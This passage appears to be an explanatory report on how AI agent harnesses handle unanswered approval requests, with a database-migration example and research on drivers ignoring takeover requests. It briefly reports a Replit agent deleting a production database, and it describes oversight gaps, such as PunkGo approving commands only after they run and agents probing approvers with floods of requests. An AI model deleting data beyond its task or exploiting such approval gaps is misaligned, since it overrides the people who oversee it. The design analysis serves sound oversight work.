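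### From the proposal to the answer

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy up the product catalog, and the agent wants to delete 40 discontinued products. The request typically goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the deletion, and the harness checks it against its rules. They may allow the action, refuse it or require approval.
2. If approval is required, the harness suspends the action before anything changes.
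3. It saves the details, including which 40 products the agent wants to delete.
4. It notifies the owner.
5. If the owner approves, the deletion runs. If the owner refuses, the model gets a message saying so and can try something else. If the owner does nothing, the request stays open or expires.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that suspends the request, saves a snapshot of its parameters, sends out the approval request and resumes only on approval. Before a tool changes anything, it can do a dry run that lists the effects, so the owner can judge a list of product names instead of a command.

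The rules in the first step determine how often the agent has to wait. PegasusAI Studio, a system for running scientific computations on shared computers, lets its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, they need approval each time they submit a computation or write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where an edit could change the agent's own permissions (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). An agent waiting for permission to rerun a failed computation can therefore keep investigating why it failed.

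Pan and Hou's system raises an action's risk by one level if it affects more than 10 items, by another if it is a batch of more than 5, and by another if it overwrites published content. A normally low-risk tool would rise through medium and high to critical if it overwrote 12 published pages in one batch.

Faults in the later steps can look like an answer from the person. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogs such faults, mostly ones found while building a desktop harness called Crewroom. If a harness keeps only one "current request", a click meant for one action can approve another that the person never saw. Giving each request its own number prevents this. If the harness shuts down while a request is open, it may send "cancel", which the model then treats as a refusal. Crewroom instead marks the request as expired and tells the model that nobody refused.

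The person also has to know that the agent is waiting. Joshi lists a status display that reads "Nothing running" while a chat waits for approval, and another that shows a waiting helper agent as failed. Neither display gives the person a reason to look for a request.

### What happens without an answer

Two other systems treat an expired request differently from Crewroom. PunkGo, which its developer Zhang describes in *Right to History* (2026), checks and records agents' actions on a personal computer. AutoSwarm coordinates a team of agents, some of which supervise others (Li, Li and Huang, *AutoSwarm*, 2026). Its requests go from one agent to another, so it shows how escalation can work but provides no evidence about how people respond.

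| What silence leads to | Where it occurs | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting without limit | Four of five harnesses in Joshi's comparison | The task may stall for good |
| One reminder, then more waiting | An option in Joshi's catalog | The task may still stall |
| Refusal on expiry | PunkGo, if the user sets a time limit | A late yes has no effect |
| Other work in the meantime | PunkGo and AutoSwarm | The other work may turn out to depend on the answer |
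| Escalation | AutoSwarm, to a supervising agent | The supervisor may know less or be busy |
| Proceeding | The first timeout in the Electric Elves, after five minutes | The agent may do what the person would have forbidden |

Joshi tested ten other harnesses by hand and could tell how five of them handled an unanswered approval request. Four of those five waited indefinitely. He describes the results as recollection, does not name the harnesses, and did not record their versions or the test dates. The results suggest that waiting indefinitely is common, but nobody can check them or tell whether those products still behave the same way.

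Joshi objects to denying a request after a timeout because doing so "answers for the person". Crewroom never answers a request automatically while the harness is running, and a test of this rule passed. The objection matters in practice because a model that receives only the message "denied" may give up a plan that the person would have approved, or try to achieve the same thing with a different command.

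A more accurate message removes much of this problem. Crewroom also requires every refusal to state that the action did not happen and to name the source of the refusal, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask. When a request expires, a harness could likewise tell the model that nobody answered in time and that the action did not happen. The person would then lose only the chance to approve the request later. That loss matters for a deletion that could run just as well tomorrow, but not for one that had to finish tonight.

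Joshi handles runs differently when they start with nobody present. If a timer starts an agent at 3 a.m., Crewroom immediately refuses any action that would need approval and reports that nobody is there. This doesn't conflict with his objection, since Crewroom never sent anyone a request. The drawback is that the owner of a scheduled task has to write rules in advance for everything the task may do.

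Crewroom determines whether somebody is present by checking who started the run. If a user gives the agent a long task at 11 p.m. and goes to bed, the run still counts as attended. A request at 2 a.m. waits until morning, whereas the same request from a scheduled run would get an immediate refusal. A harness could instead check for recent activity, such as typing, but a person reading quietly at the screen would then seem absent.

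#### Expiry as a refusal

PunkGo suspends only the action that needs approval, and the agent can continue with other actions. If the user has set a time limit and it passes, PunkGo treats the request as rejected.

PunkGo also gives each agent a budget of "energy", which limits how much it may do. Running a command uses at least 25 units. PunkGo reserves the full amount while a request is pending and keeps 20% of it if the person rejects the request or it expires. An agent with 100 units could therefore have four 25-unit requests open at once. If it made them one at a time and all of them expired, it could make 16 before it had too little energy left to ask again.

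The charge is meant to stop an agent from flooding the approver with requests to test what they will allow. It also keeps an approver from waking up to hundreds of requests. But it penalizes an agent for asking a sensible question at a bad time, because an expired request incurs the same charge as a rejected one. A smaller charge for expired requests would distinguish the two cases, but it would also do less to discourage flooding at night.

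PunkGo's approval step also has a gap, because by the time PunkGo can hold a command's record for approval, the command has already run. The agent, not PunkGo, runs the command and then submits the record, which must include the exit code, a number that exists only after the command has finished. To prevent commands from running before approval, the software that runs them must wait for approval too.

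#### Expiry with the question still open

In AutoSwarm, an agent can mark a question as requiring an answer before it continues. The work that depends on the answer then stops, while unrelated work goes on. If no answer arrives within the waiting time, the question stays open. Depending on the configuration, either the agent continues with a note that the question is unresolved, or the question goes to the supervisor of the agent responsible for the stalled work.

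The supervisor receives the original question and the available evidence. It can ask for clarification, give the work to another agent, or decide that the answer is no longer needed. If work continues after a timeout, any later work that depends on the missing result stays blocked, because the timeout does not count as acceptance.

AutoSwarm also separates reading a message from answering it. An acknowledgment records that the recipient has seen the question, but only a linked reply ends the wait. The same distinction would help when the recipient is a person. A manager who taps "seen" on a phone has confirmed that the request arrived, which gives the agent a reason to wait longer before escalating.

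Before an agent starts waiting, AutoSwarm checks that the recipient of its request can answer without needing the agent's unfinished work. Otherwise each could wait for the other forever. The same can happen with a person, for example when an agent waits for a manager to approve a budget and the manager waits for the agent's draft before approving it.

#### Guarantees of progress

Some designs come with a formal claim that tasks cannot get stuck, but these claims do not cover cases where a person never answers. Pan and Hou argue that no valid task can permanently stall, because every unfinished state in their protocol has a possible next step. If that step needs approval, the task still cannot continue until someone gives it.

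*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that authorizes agents' actions and similarly claims that every action eventually gets one of three decisions: permit, deny or defer. Since "defer" counts as a decision, an action can wait indefinitely for a person without violating this guarantee. The system can end a deferral with a timeout, but only if somebody configures one.

### Approvals that arrive late

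An approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose an agent asks at 6 p.m. for permission to refund a customer €200. At 8 p.m. a colleague who doesn't know about the request makes the refund by hand. The manager approves the agent's request at 9 a.m. the next day. If the harness runs the saved action without checking whether the refund is still owed, the customer gets the money twice.

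A snapshot of the parameters doesn't prevent this, because it records that the manager approved €200 for this customer but not what has happened to the customer's account since.

PunkGo solves part of the problem by resubmitting the action after approval as if it were new. Two markers on the resubmitted action keep PunkGo from asking for approval again or reserving the cost twice. PunkGo also checks that the agent is still active and still has permission, because either may have changed during the wait. These checks would stop an agent whose access the manager had revoked overnight, but they would not stop the second refund, because the agent still has permission to make refunds.

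Faramesh goes further because a person's approval does not authorize the action directly. The approval becomes one of the facts the system considers when it evaluates the action again:

decision = Eval(A, P, S)

Here A is the exact action, P is the current set of policies, and S is the current state of the system, which now includes the approval. In one of Fatmi's examples, an agent wants to send an email and Faramesh defers the decision. At the second evaluation, Faramesh denies the same email if the policy has become stricter or the relevant state has changed. For the refund, the second evaluation would help only if S included the customer's refund history and a policy compared the two amounts.

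A Faramesh permit can also specify the earliest and latest times it can be used. If the action has not run by the latest time, Faramesh must evaluate it again. An operator can revoke a permit before the agent uses it, and a permit can be limited to one use. In a test with a million copies of the same request, no action ran twice. This protects against an agent that repeats a request, but not against the colleague, who made the refund by another route.

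The extra evaluation takes very little time. When 500 processes were waiting for the same approval, half received the result within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival, and 95% within 8.4 milliseconds. Fatmi, who works for the company that makes Faramesh, ran these tests on one computer, so they don't show how it performs in a large organization. But even if it were a hundred times slower, it would add less than a second to a wait for a person that may have lasted hours.

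After a second evaluation, the approver may find that they said yes and nothing happened, so the harness should report which fact changed and offer a new request. It could also repeat the dry run after approval and compare the result with the list the approver saw. If the 40 discontinued products have become 43, the agent should ask again, because nobody has agreed to delete the additional three.

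How long an approval should stay valid depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. An approval to correct a spelling mistake on a web page could safely last for weeks, while one to buy shares at the current price may be out of date within a minute.

### A database migration at 2 a.m.

The timing of an agent's pause matters as much as its length, as this example with invented numbers shows. An online shop keeps 12 million orders in a database table, with each delivery address in a single column. An agent has to split the addresses into street, postcode and city, which takes an hour. It plans to start at 2 a.m., when the shop receives only three orders a minute. The person who can approve the change is asleep until 7.

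Suppose first that the agent makes the whole change in one transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect either completely or not at all. The transaction locks the table until it ends, so no new orders can come in. At 2:30, halfway through, the agent finds some addresses that don't fit the new format and wants approval for a way to handle them. If undoing the work takes as long as doing it, the choices compare as follows:

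| Choice | State of the table until 7 a.m. | Orders blocked after 2:30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask at 2:00 and pause before starting | Old format, unlocked | 0 |
| Pause halfway | Half-converted and locked | 810 |
| Roll back | Old format, unlocked from 3:00 | 90 |
| Proceed without approval | New format, unlocked from 3:00 | 90 |

Pausing halfway is the worst choice, although it might look cautious. The lock stays in place for four and a half hours, and the shop loses three orders every minute it is held. The half-converted data itself does no harm, because other programs can't read changes from an unfinished transaction.

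Rolling back frees the table as soon as proceeding would, and it blocks the same number of orders. After a rollback, the approver finds the old table in the morning and a question about how to handle the odd addresses, whereas proceeding would leave a new table in which some addresses may have lost their apartment numbers. Rolling back is better here unless something else needs the new format by morning.

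Pausing before the migration starts is better still, if the agent can find the problem that early. A dry run on a copy of the data could have revealed the odd addresses before the agent locked anything. The main drawback of pausing is that the quiet hours pass while the agent waits. If the approval comes at 7 a.m., the migration may have to wait until the next night, and the harness should not start it immediately just because permission has arrived.

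#### Making a pause safe

The agent can also split the migration into steps that each leave the database in a usable state:

1. Add the new columns, leaving them empty.
2. Change the shop's software so that it writes each new address to both the old and the new columns.
3. Copy the existing addresses in 1,200 batches of 10,000, finishing each batch before starting the next. At 3 seconds a batch, this takes an hour.
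4. Switch the shop to reading from the new columns.
5. Delete the old column.

The agent can now stop at many more points:

| Where it stops | Can it wait until morning? | How to go back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before step 1 | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| In the middle of a batch | No, because the batch's rows are locked | Finish or undo the batch, which takes seconds |
| Between two batches | Yes, because the shop still reads the complete old column | Stop writing to the new columns and delete them |
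| After step 4 | Yes, because the shop still writes to both | Switch back to the old column |
| After step 5 | Yes, but the old addresses are gone | Rebuild them or restore a backup |

If the agent finds the odd addresses after batch 600, it can skip them, finish the batch and wait. No orders fail, and the shop only has to use some extra storage and write each address twice.

Step 5, deleting the old column, most needs a person's approval. If the new columns are missing apartment numbers, the shop can't recover them from the old column once it is deleted. Restoring the 1 a.m. backup at 7 a.m. would lose six hours of orders, or 1,080 at the night-time rate. The deletion is rarely urgent, so the agent can ask for approval and leave the column in place for a week.

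Even when the data is consistent and the locks are released, a suspended agent may still hold an open database connection and a password that gives it administrator access. Anyone who gains control of the process during a five-hour wait can use them. If the password is temporary and expires after an hour, the agent cannot continue at 7 a.m. with it. The agent should therefore record its progress, close the connection, discard the password and get a new one after the approval. PegasusAI Studio already creates a new access token for its job scheduler each time a user's session starts.

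Computing resources can also stay occupied without anyone noticing. Thareja and colleagues describe a test in which a step that usually takes seconds occupied a slot on a worker machine for 40 minutes, while the run's page showed no failure. Studio now flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. The stuck step was not waiting for a person, but a similar alarm would reveal an agent that paused while still holding a lock.

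Whoever approves the start of a migration should also approve its rollback at the same time. Otherwise, if the harness requires approval for every change to the database, the agent may have to ask permission to undo its own work, and that request would also wait until 7 a.m.

#### Asking before the approver goes home

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval at 5 p.m., nine hours before the 2 a.m. start, so that even an approver who takes three hours to reply doesn't delay anything. A permit like those in Faramesh could be valid only from 2 to 4 a.m. At 2 a.m. the harness would check that the backup had finished, the disk had enough space and the dry run still gave the same result. If any check failed, the agent would not start.

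Advance approval covers only problems the approver could foresee. The agent might still run into an unexpected one at 2:30, so it also needs safe stopping points and permission to roll back.

Limiting an agent's access can prevent damage even when nobody is awake and no rule requires approval. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database (one in live use). Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. An agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the real database.

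### Matching the default to the action

A single timeout rule for everything an agent does would be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. They do not prescribe a timeout for each class, but their order suggests some defaults:

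| Class of action | Reversibility according to Hsu and colleagues | Plausible default when nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a memo for a person | Fully reversible | Proceed and mark the open question |
| Open an internal ticket | Reversible | Proceed and notify somebody |
| Place a hold or block a card | Partially reversible | Depends on the harm from each error |
| Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Hold |
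| Pay out money | Irreversible | Hold or refuse |
| Change access rights or deploy to production | Irreversible, and increases other risks | Refuse, or hold before the first change |

Reversibility alone isn't enough to decide whether an agent should act while it waits, because a reversible action can still do harm. If a bank's software agent suspects fraud and nobody answers its request for approval, blocking the card for an hour may prevent a large theft, but it may also leave an innocent customer unable to pay for a hotel room. A temporary block is still easier to put right than a completed transfer, so it can serve as a fallback while the request is pending.

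Hsu and colleagues also grade agents by who takes over when the agent cannot continue, much as J3016 does for cars. At their tier T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. At T4, the agent must enter a defined and tested safe state by itself, and a person hears about it afterward. They argue that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. The migration supports this, since an agent that can roll back by itself at 2:30 does less damage than one that has to wake somebody first.

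To qualify for T4, a system should have evidence that it can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data, reverse changes and recover fully. A pause button demonstrates only the first of these. In the single-transaction version of the migration, pressing the button at 2:30 would stop the agent but leave the table locked.

Even when an action is harmless, proceeding without an answer may produce a result the user did not want. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74% compared with agents that could not interact with anyone. That was the largest improvement, on tasks with missing information, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The figure also doesn't account for the time spent waiting for an answer.

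Organizations that run agents could measure approval times themselves. Hsu and colleagues propose recording these times, along with how often people edit or reject an agent's proposals, mainly to detect approvers who no longer read the requests. If the records also include requests that nobody answered, organizations could use them to estimate the response hazard needed to choose a timeout, which is how likely a pending request is to be answered in the next moment, given how long it has already waited.

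## Whether a reliable fallback teaches people to ignore requests

An engineer who knows that a software agent can safely roll back its own database migration has little reason to get out of bed when the agent asks for help. A driver near the end of a film may likewise see little reason to answer a takeover request from a car that can stop by itself. Economists call this risk compensation, when people take less care because a safety measure has reduced the consequences of carelessness.

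A person who notices a request and weighs up the consequences will answer if:

effort of answering < cost of a stop + chance that the fallback fails × loss if it fails

Suppose a driver would pay €2 to keep watching a film. An automatic stop costs him €1 in lost time, and a crash would cost him €100,000. If one stop in 1,000 ends in a crash, ignoring the takeover request has an expected cost of €101, so he takes over. If only one in a million does, the expected cost falls to €1.10, and he keeps watching.

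The sum includes only the driver's own losses, not those of people in the cars behind, so ignoring a request can be sensible for the driver and still be bad overall.

Real drivers don't know how often the fallback fails, and they learn very little about it from experience. If one stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, a driver who ignores ten requests a year will go 1,000 years on average before crashing. Until then, every ignored request ends without a crash, which suggests to the driver that ignoring requests is safe.

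### One million requests

Suppose a fleet of cars makes one million takeover requests. Drivers ignore 1% of them, so the cars make 10,000 automatic stops, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. Takeovers are safer, with one crash in 100,000. Engineers then make the automatic stops ten times safer. Drivers come to trust them and ignore 20% of requests, which raises the number of stops to 200,000.

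| Crash risk per stop | Requests ignored | Crashes after stops | Crashes after takeovers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 (old fallback) | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 in 16,800 | 20% | 11.9 | 8 | 19.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If drivers had kept answering, the better fallback would have nearly halved the number of crashes. Instead the total rises from 19.9 to 28, because stops become 20 times as common but only ten times as safe. To avoid an increase, the new stop would have to be about 17 times as safe as the old one. (It doesn't need the full factor of 20, because each ignored request also removes a takeover that might have gone wrong.)

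If one stop in 100,000 leads to a crash, stopping is as safe as a takeover, and the share of requests that drivers ignore no longer affects the total number of crashes. If stops are safer than that, ignoring requests reduces crashes. The comparison should also include other harm, such as an ambulance stuck behind the stopped car.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the share of requests drivers ignore jumps from 1% to 20%. With one crash in 10,000 stops, the new fallback is still an improvement as long as drivers ignore fewer than 11% of requests. In practice, its benefit therefore depends on how strongly people respond to a safety measure.

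### Seat belts and taxi brakes

Researchers have argued about this for half a century, mostly over cars. The first US safety regulations, in 1966, required seat belts and other devices in new vehicles. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the regulations, compared it with the actual rate, and concluded that less careful driving had canceled out virtually the whole benefit. He recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant could find no benefit, and that they identified the change in behavior when they investigated further.

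Comparisons of national death rates over time are weak evidence of this, because other laws, publicity campaigns and new technology can also change the rates. Later estimates disagreed. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefit appeared much larger. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. But in *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) judged the effect large enough to matter, though their estimate was imprecise. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests found some compensation but relied on aggregate data. Such data can't show whether the drivers who gained protection were the ones who became less careful.

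Seat belt data are also hard to interpret because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use can be correlated with deaths even if belts don't change how anybody drives. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, dealt with this by using seat belt laws as an instrument, estimating the effect of belts from the changes in use that the laws produced. Their data covered all US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

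Cohen and Einav looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who aren't protected by drivers' seat belts. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises. The study found no statistically significant effect on their deaths, while each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation when they didn't account for why people wear belts, but these findings disappeared when they did.

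Seat belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising their use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. One possible reason for the gap is compensation. Another is that cautious people, who crash less anyway, are more likely to obey a seat belt law.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Most of their models showed no effect on people outside the vehicles. However, when they gave populous states more weight, a change to this stricter kind of law was associated with more deaths outside the vehicles in three of four versions. So there may be some compensation,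 but it is very unlikely to cancel the benefit of seat belts.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a study that came closer to an experiment. Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking. They were testing risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a target level. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

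The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment is a strength because it rules out reckless drivers having chosen the taxis with better brakes. But the theory requires drivers to offset the entire benefit, and six ways of offsetting some of it don't necessarily add up to all of it.

A safety device can also fall short for reasons other than carelessness. TRL, a British transport research organization, reported an increase in accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes. It suspected that the design kept many drivers from benefiting, even if they understood the system, and suggested that differences in physical strength might be one reason.

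None of these figures can be used to estimate the share of takeover requests that drivers would ignore. A driver wearing a seat belt still has to drive and still fears a crash, whereas ignoring a request takes no effort. On the other hand, a driver who ignores a request soon ends up in a stationary car, which is much more noticeable than a slightly higher chance of a crash.

If people have a target level of risk, each improvement in the fallback should make them a little more careless. In a rival theory by Näätänen and Summala, drivers keep a safety margin and either perceive a risk or don't. Once the fallback is good enough that nobody perceives a risk, further improvements would improve safety without changing behavior.

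### Drivers who know the car will stop

A more direct test is to tell only some drivers about the automatic stop. Ichinose, Zhou and colleagues examined how this information affects drivers' behavior in *To Explore driver's behavioral adaptations in providing information about minimal risk maneuver* (2021), and the same group published a simulator study the following year. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes the later study, in which the car approached roadworks, announced the problem twice beforehand and gave drivers 10 seconds to take over. All of them did, including those who had learned that the car could stop by itself.

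Three of the 14 informed drivers then crashed, compared with one of the 14 uninformed drivers. The researchers attributed the difference to poorer mental and physical readiness. That would be a subtler form of risk compensation, in which people still respond to requests but prepare less. With only four crashes, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the information had no effect, at least three of the four crashes would still occur in the informed group about 30% of the time.

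In Karakaya's own simulator experiments, most drivers intervened even though the car didn't need their help. The car detected an obstacle in its lane, announced that it would stop, and could do so by itself. About 64% of 56 drivers in one experiment and 73% of 36 in another intervened at least once. Most wanted to overtake the obstacle instead of stopping behind it. In terms of the inequality, they disliked the stop enough to make some effort to avoid it. These drivers heard an announcement, not a request, so we can't infer from the percentages how many requests they would have answered. They had also had very little time to get used to the system.

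Longer exposure is more concerning. *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, by Wörle and Metz, describes a simulator study in which 30 people used a Level 3 system for six drives of 30 to 90 minutes each. The car gave them 15 seconds to take over when it reached its limits, which happened two to five times per drive. The researchers told them they had to stay alert enough to respond, but about half slept at some point.

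The researchers designed two of the drives to be dull, and one of these began at 6 a.m. after no more than four hours' sleep, so much of the sleep in the car may have been involuntary. But some participants said they would sleep in such a car in real life, and most of those understood that it wasn't allowed. The participants who said they would sleep trusted the system more than the others did. In interviews, most said they would sleep only in certain circumstances and after some experience with the car.

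The participants willing to sleep had more takeovers after waking than the other participants, and made fewer errors in them. They may have been better drivers or had more practice. Whatever the reason, their experience gave them little cause to stop sleeping. The inequality predicts this kind of learning, but they may have slept because they were bored and trusted the automation's ordinary driving, without considering what the car would do if nobody answered a takeover request.

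There is little direct evidence about drivers. None of these experiments varied the fallback's reliability and counted unanswered requests, and none followed people through months of ordinary use.

Buncefield is a workplace example of people relying on a fallback. Supervisors there had come to treat alarms meant to catch mistakes as part of the routine, so nobody was watching the tank's fuel level closely when the gauge stuck.

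### Making it worthwhile to answer

A designer can make the fallback unattractive to use without making it less safe. In the example of the driver watching a film, raising the cost of a stop from €1 to €3 is enough to make him take over, even if the fallback never fails. The UN lane-keeping rule already does something like this by blocking the automation until the next engine start, but restarting takes only a few seconds. Losing the system for the rest of the day would matter more to a commuter who uses the time to work.

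The inconvenience should fall on the driver, not the surrounding traffic. Keeping the car stationary for ten minutes as a punishment would be absurd on a motorway. Locking the driver out of the automation is better, but he must then drive manually, and if he ignored the request because he was asleep, he may be in poor condition to do so. Starting the lockout on the next trip, after he has had a chance to rest, would avoid this.

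Deterrents can influence the decision to take a nap, but they have no effect on someone who is already asleep or has had a stroke. Some participants were willing to sleep even though they knew the rule, so a prohibition alone may not be enough.

A lockout should also spare drivers who miss a request for an innocent reason. Suppose a careful driver misses 1% of requests and a careless one ignores 20%. Over 20 requests, assuming that each is independent of the others, the two would face these chances of a lockout:

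| Lockout after | Careful driver | Careless driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unanswered request | 18% | 99% |
| Two unanswered requests | 1.7% | 93% |

A penalty that begins only at the second unanswered request, much like the one in UN Regulation 171 for Level 2 cars, affects most careless drivers but very few careful ones.

Such a rule needs a log of who failed to respond, which would also help designers find bad requests. A driver who ignores requests everywhere is probably the problem, but if dozens of drivers ignore the request at the same junction, the designers should examine the request. The log deters people only if someone uses it, such as an insurer after a crash or an employer who runs a fleet. It should record illness and late answers separately from ignored requests, because neither is a decision to ignore the car.

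### Hasty takeovers and workarounds

A penalty for missing a deadline gives drivers a reason to grab the wheel at the last second, even if they don't know what is around them. In the example with a million requests, suppose a penalty cuts the share of ignored requests from 20% back to 1%. Crashes fall from 28 to 10.9 if takeovers stay as safe as before. But if haste makes each takeover 2.7 times as dangerous, the total returns to about 28.

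Karakaya's experiments show that this is plausible. Drivers faced no penalty, yet some steered into the next lane without reliably detecting vehicles coming from behind, and four of them crashed in the first experiment. For half of the participants, the car ignored the pedals and resisted steering. They intervened about as often as the others, some by forcing the wheel, and had more accidents and other dangerous events in total. A driver who can steer but can't brake or accelerate has few ways to avoid a collision, so Karakaya concludes that a design that blocks the driver has to block all the controls.

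Advice worked better than resistance. In the second experiment, a head-up display marked the obstacle, and an enhanced version also recommended what to do. When there was traffic in the next lane, 70% of drivers with the basic display still tried to overtake on that side, compared with 21% of those with the enhanced one. The recommendations made interventions less dangerous, though they didn't reduce the number of drivers who intervened. A designer who penalizes unanswered requests could combine the penalty with advice like this, and base the penalty on a pattern of unanswered requests over several trips so that no single deadline is worth a reckless takeover.

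Workarounds are common where a car requires regular proof of attention. Wörle and Metz cite interviews with 103 users of a Level 2 system, 21 of whom had found ways to drive with their hands off the wheel, such as attaching a weight to it or steadying it with their knees. Train drivers did much the same with brake shoes and flagsticks. Both cases suggest that some people will defeat a check that annoys them all day, so it won't work when it matters. Neither case shows that a lockout would produce more cheating, because nobody compared systems with and without one.

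Making fewer needless requests avoids most of these problems. If engineers could eliminate half of the million requests without creating new dangers, the 28 crashes would fall to 14, even if drivers still ignored 20% of the rest. Drivers might also ignore a smaller share once they found that most requests were necessary. Under the UN lane-keeping rule, a car can't withdraw a request, so it stops if the driver ignores one, even if the request was needless.
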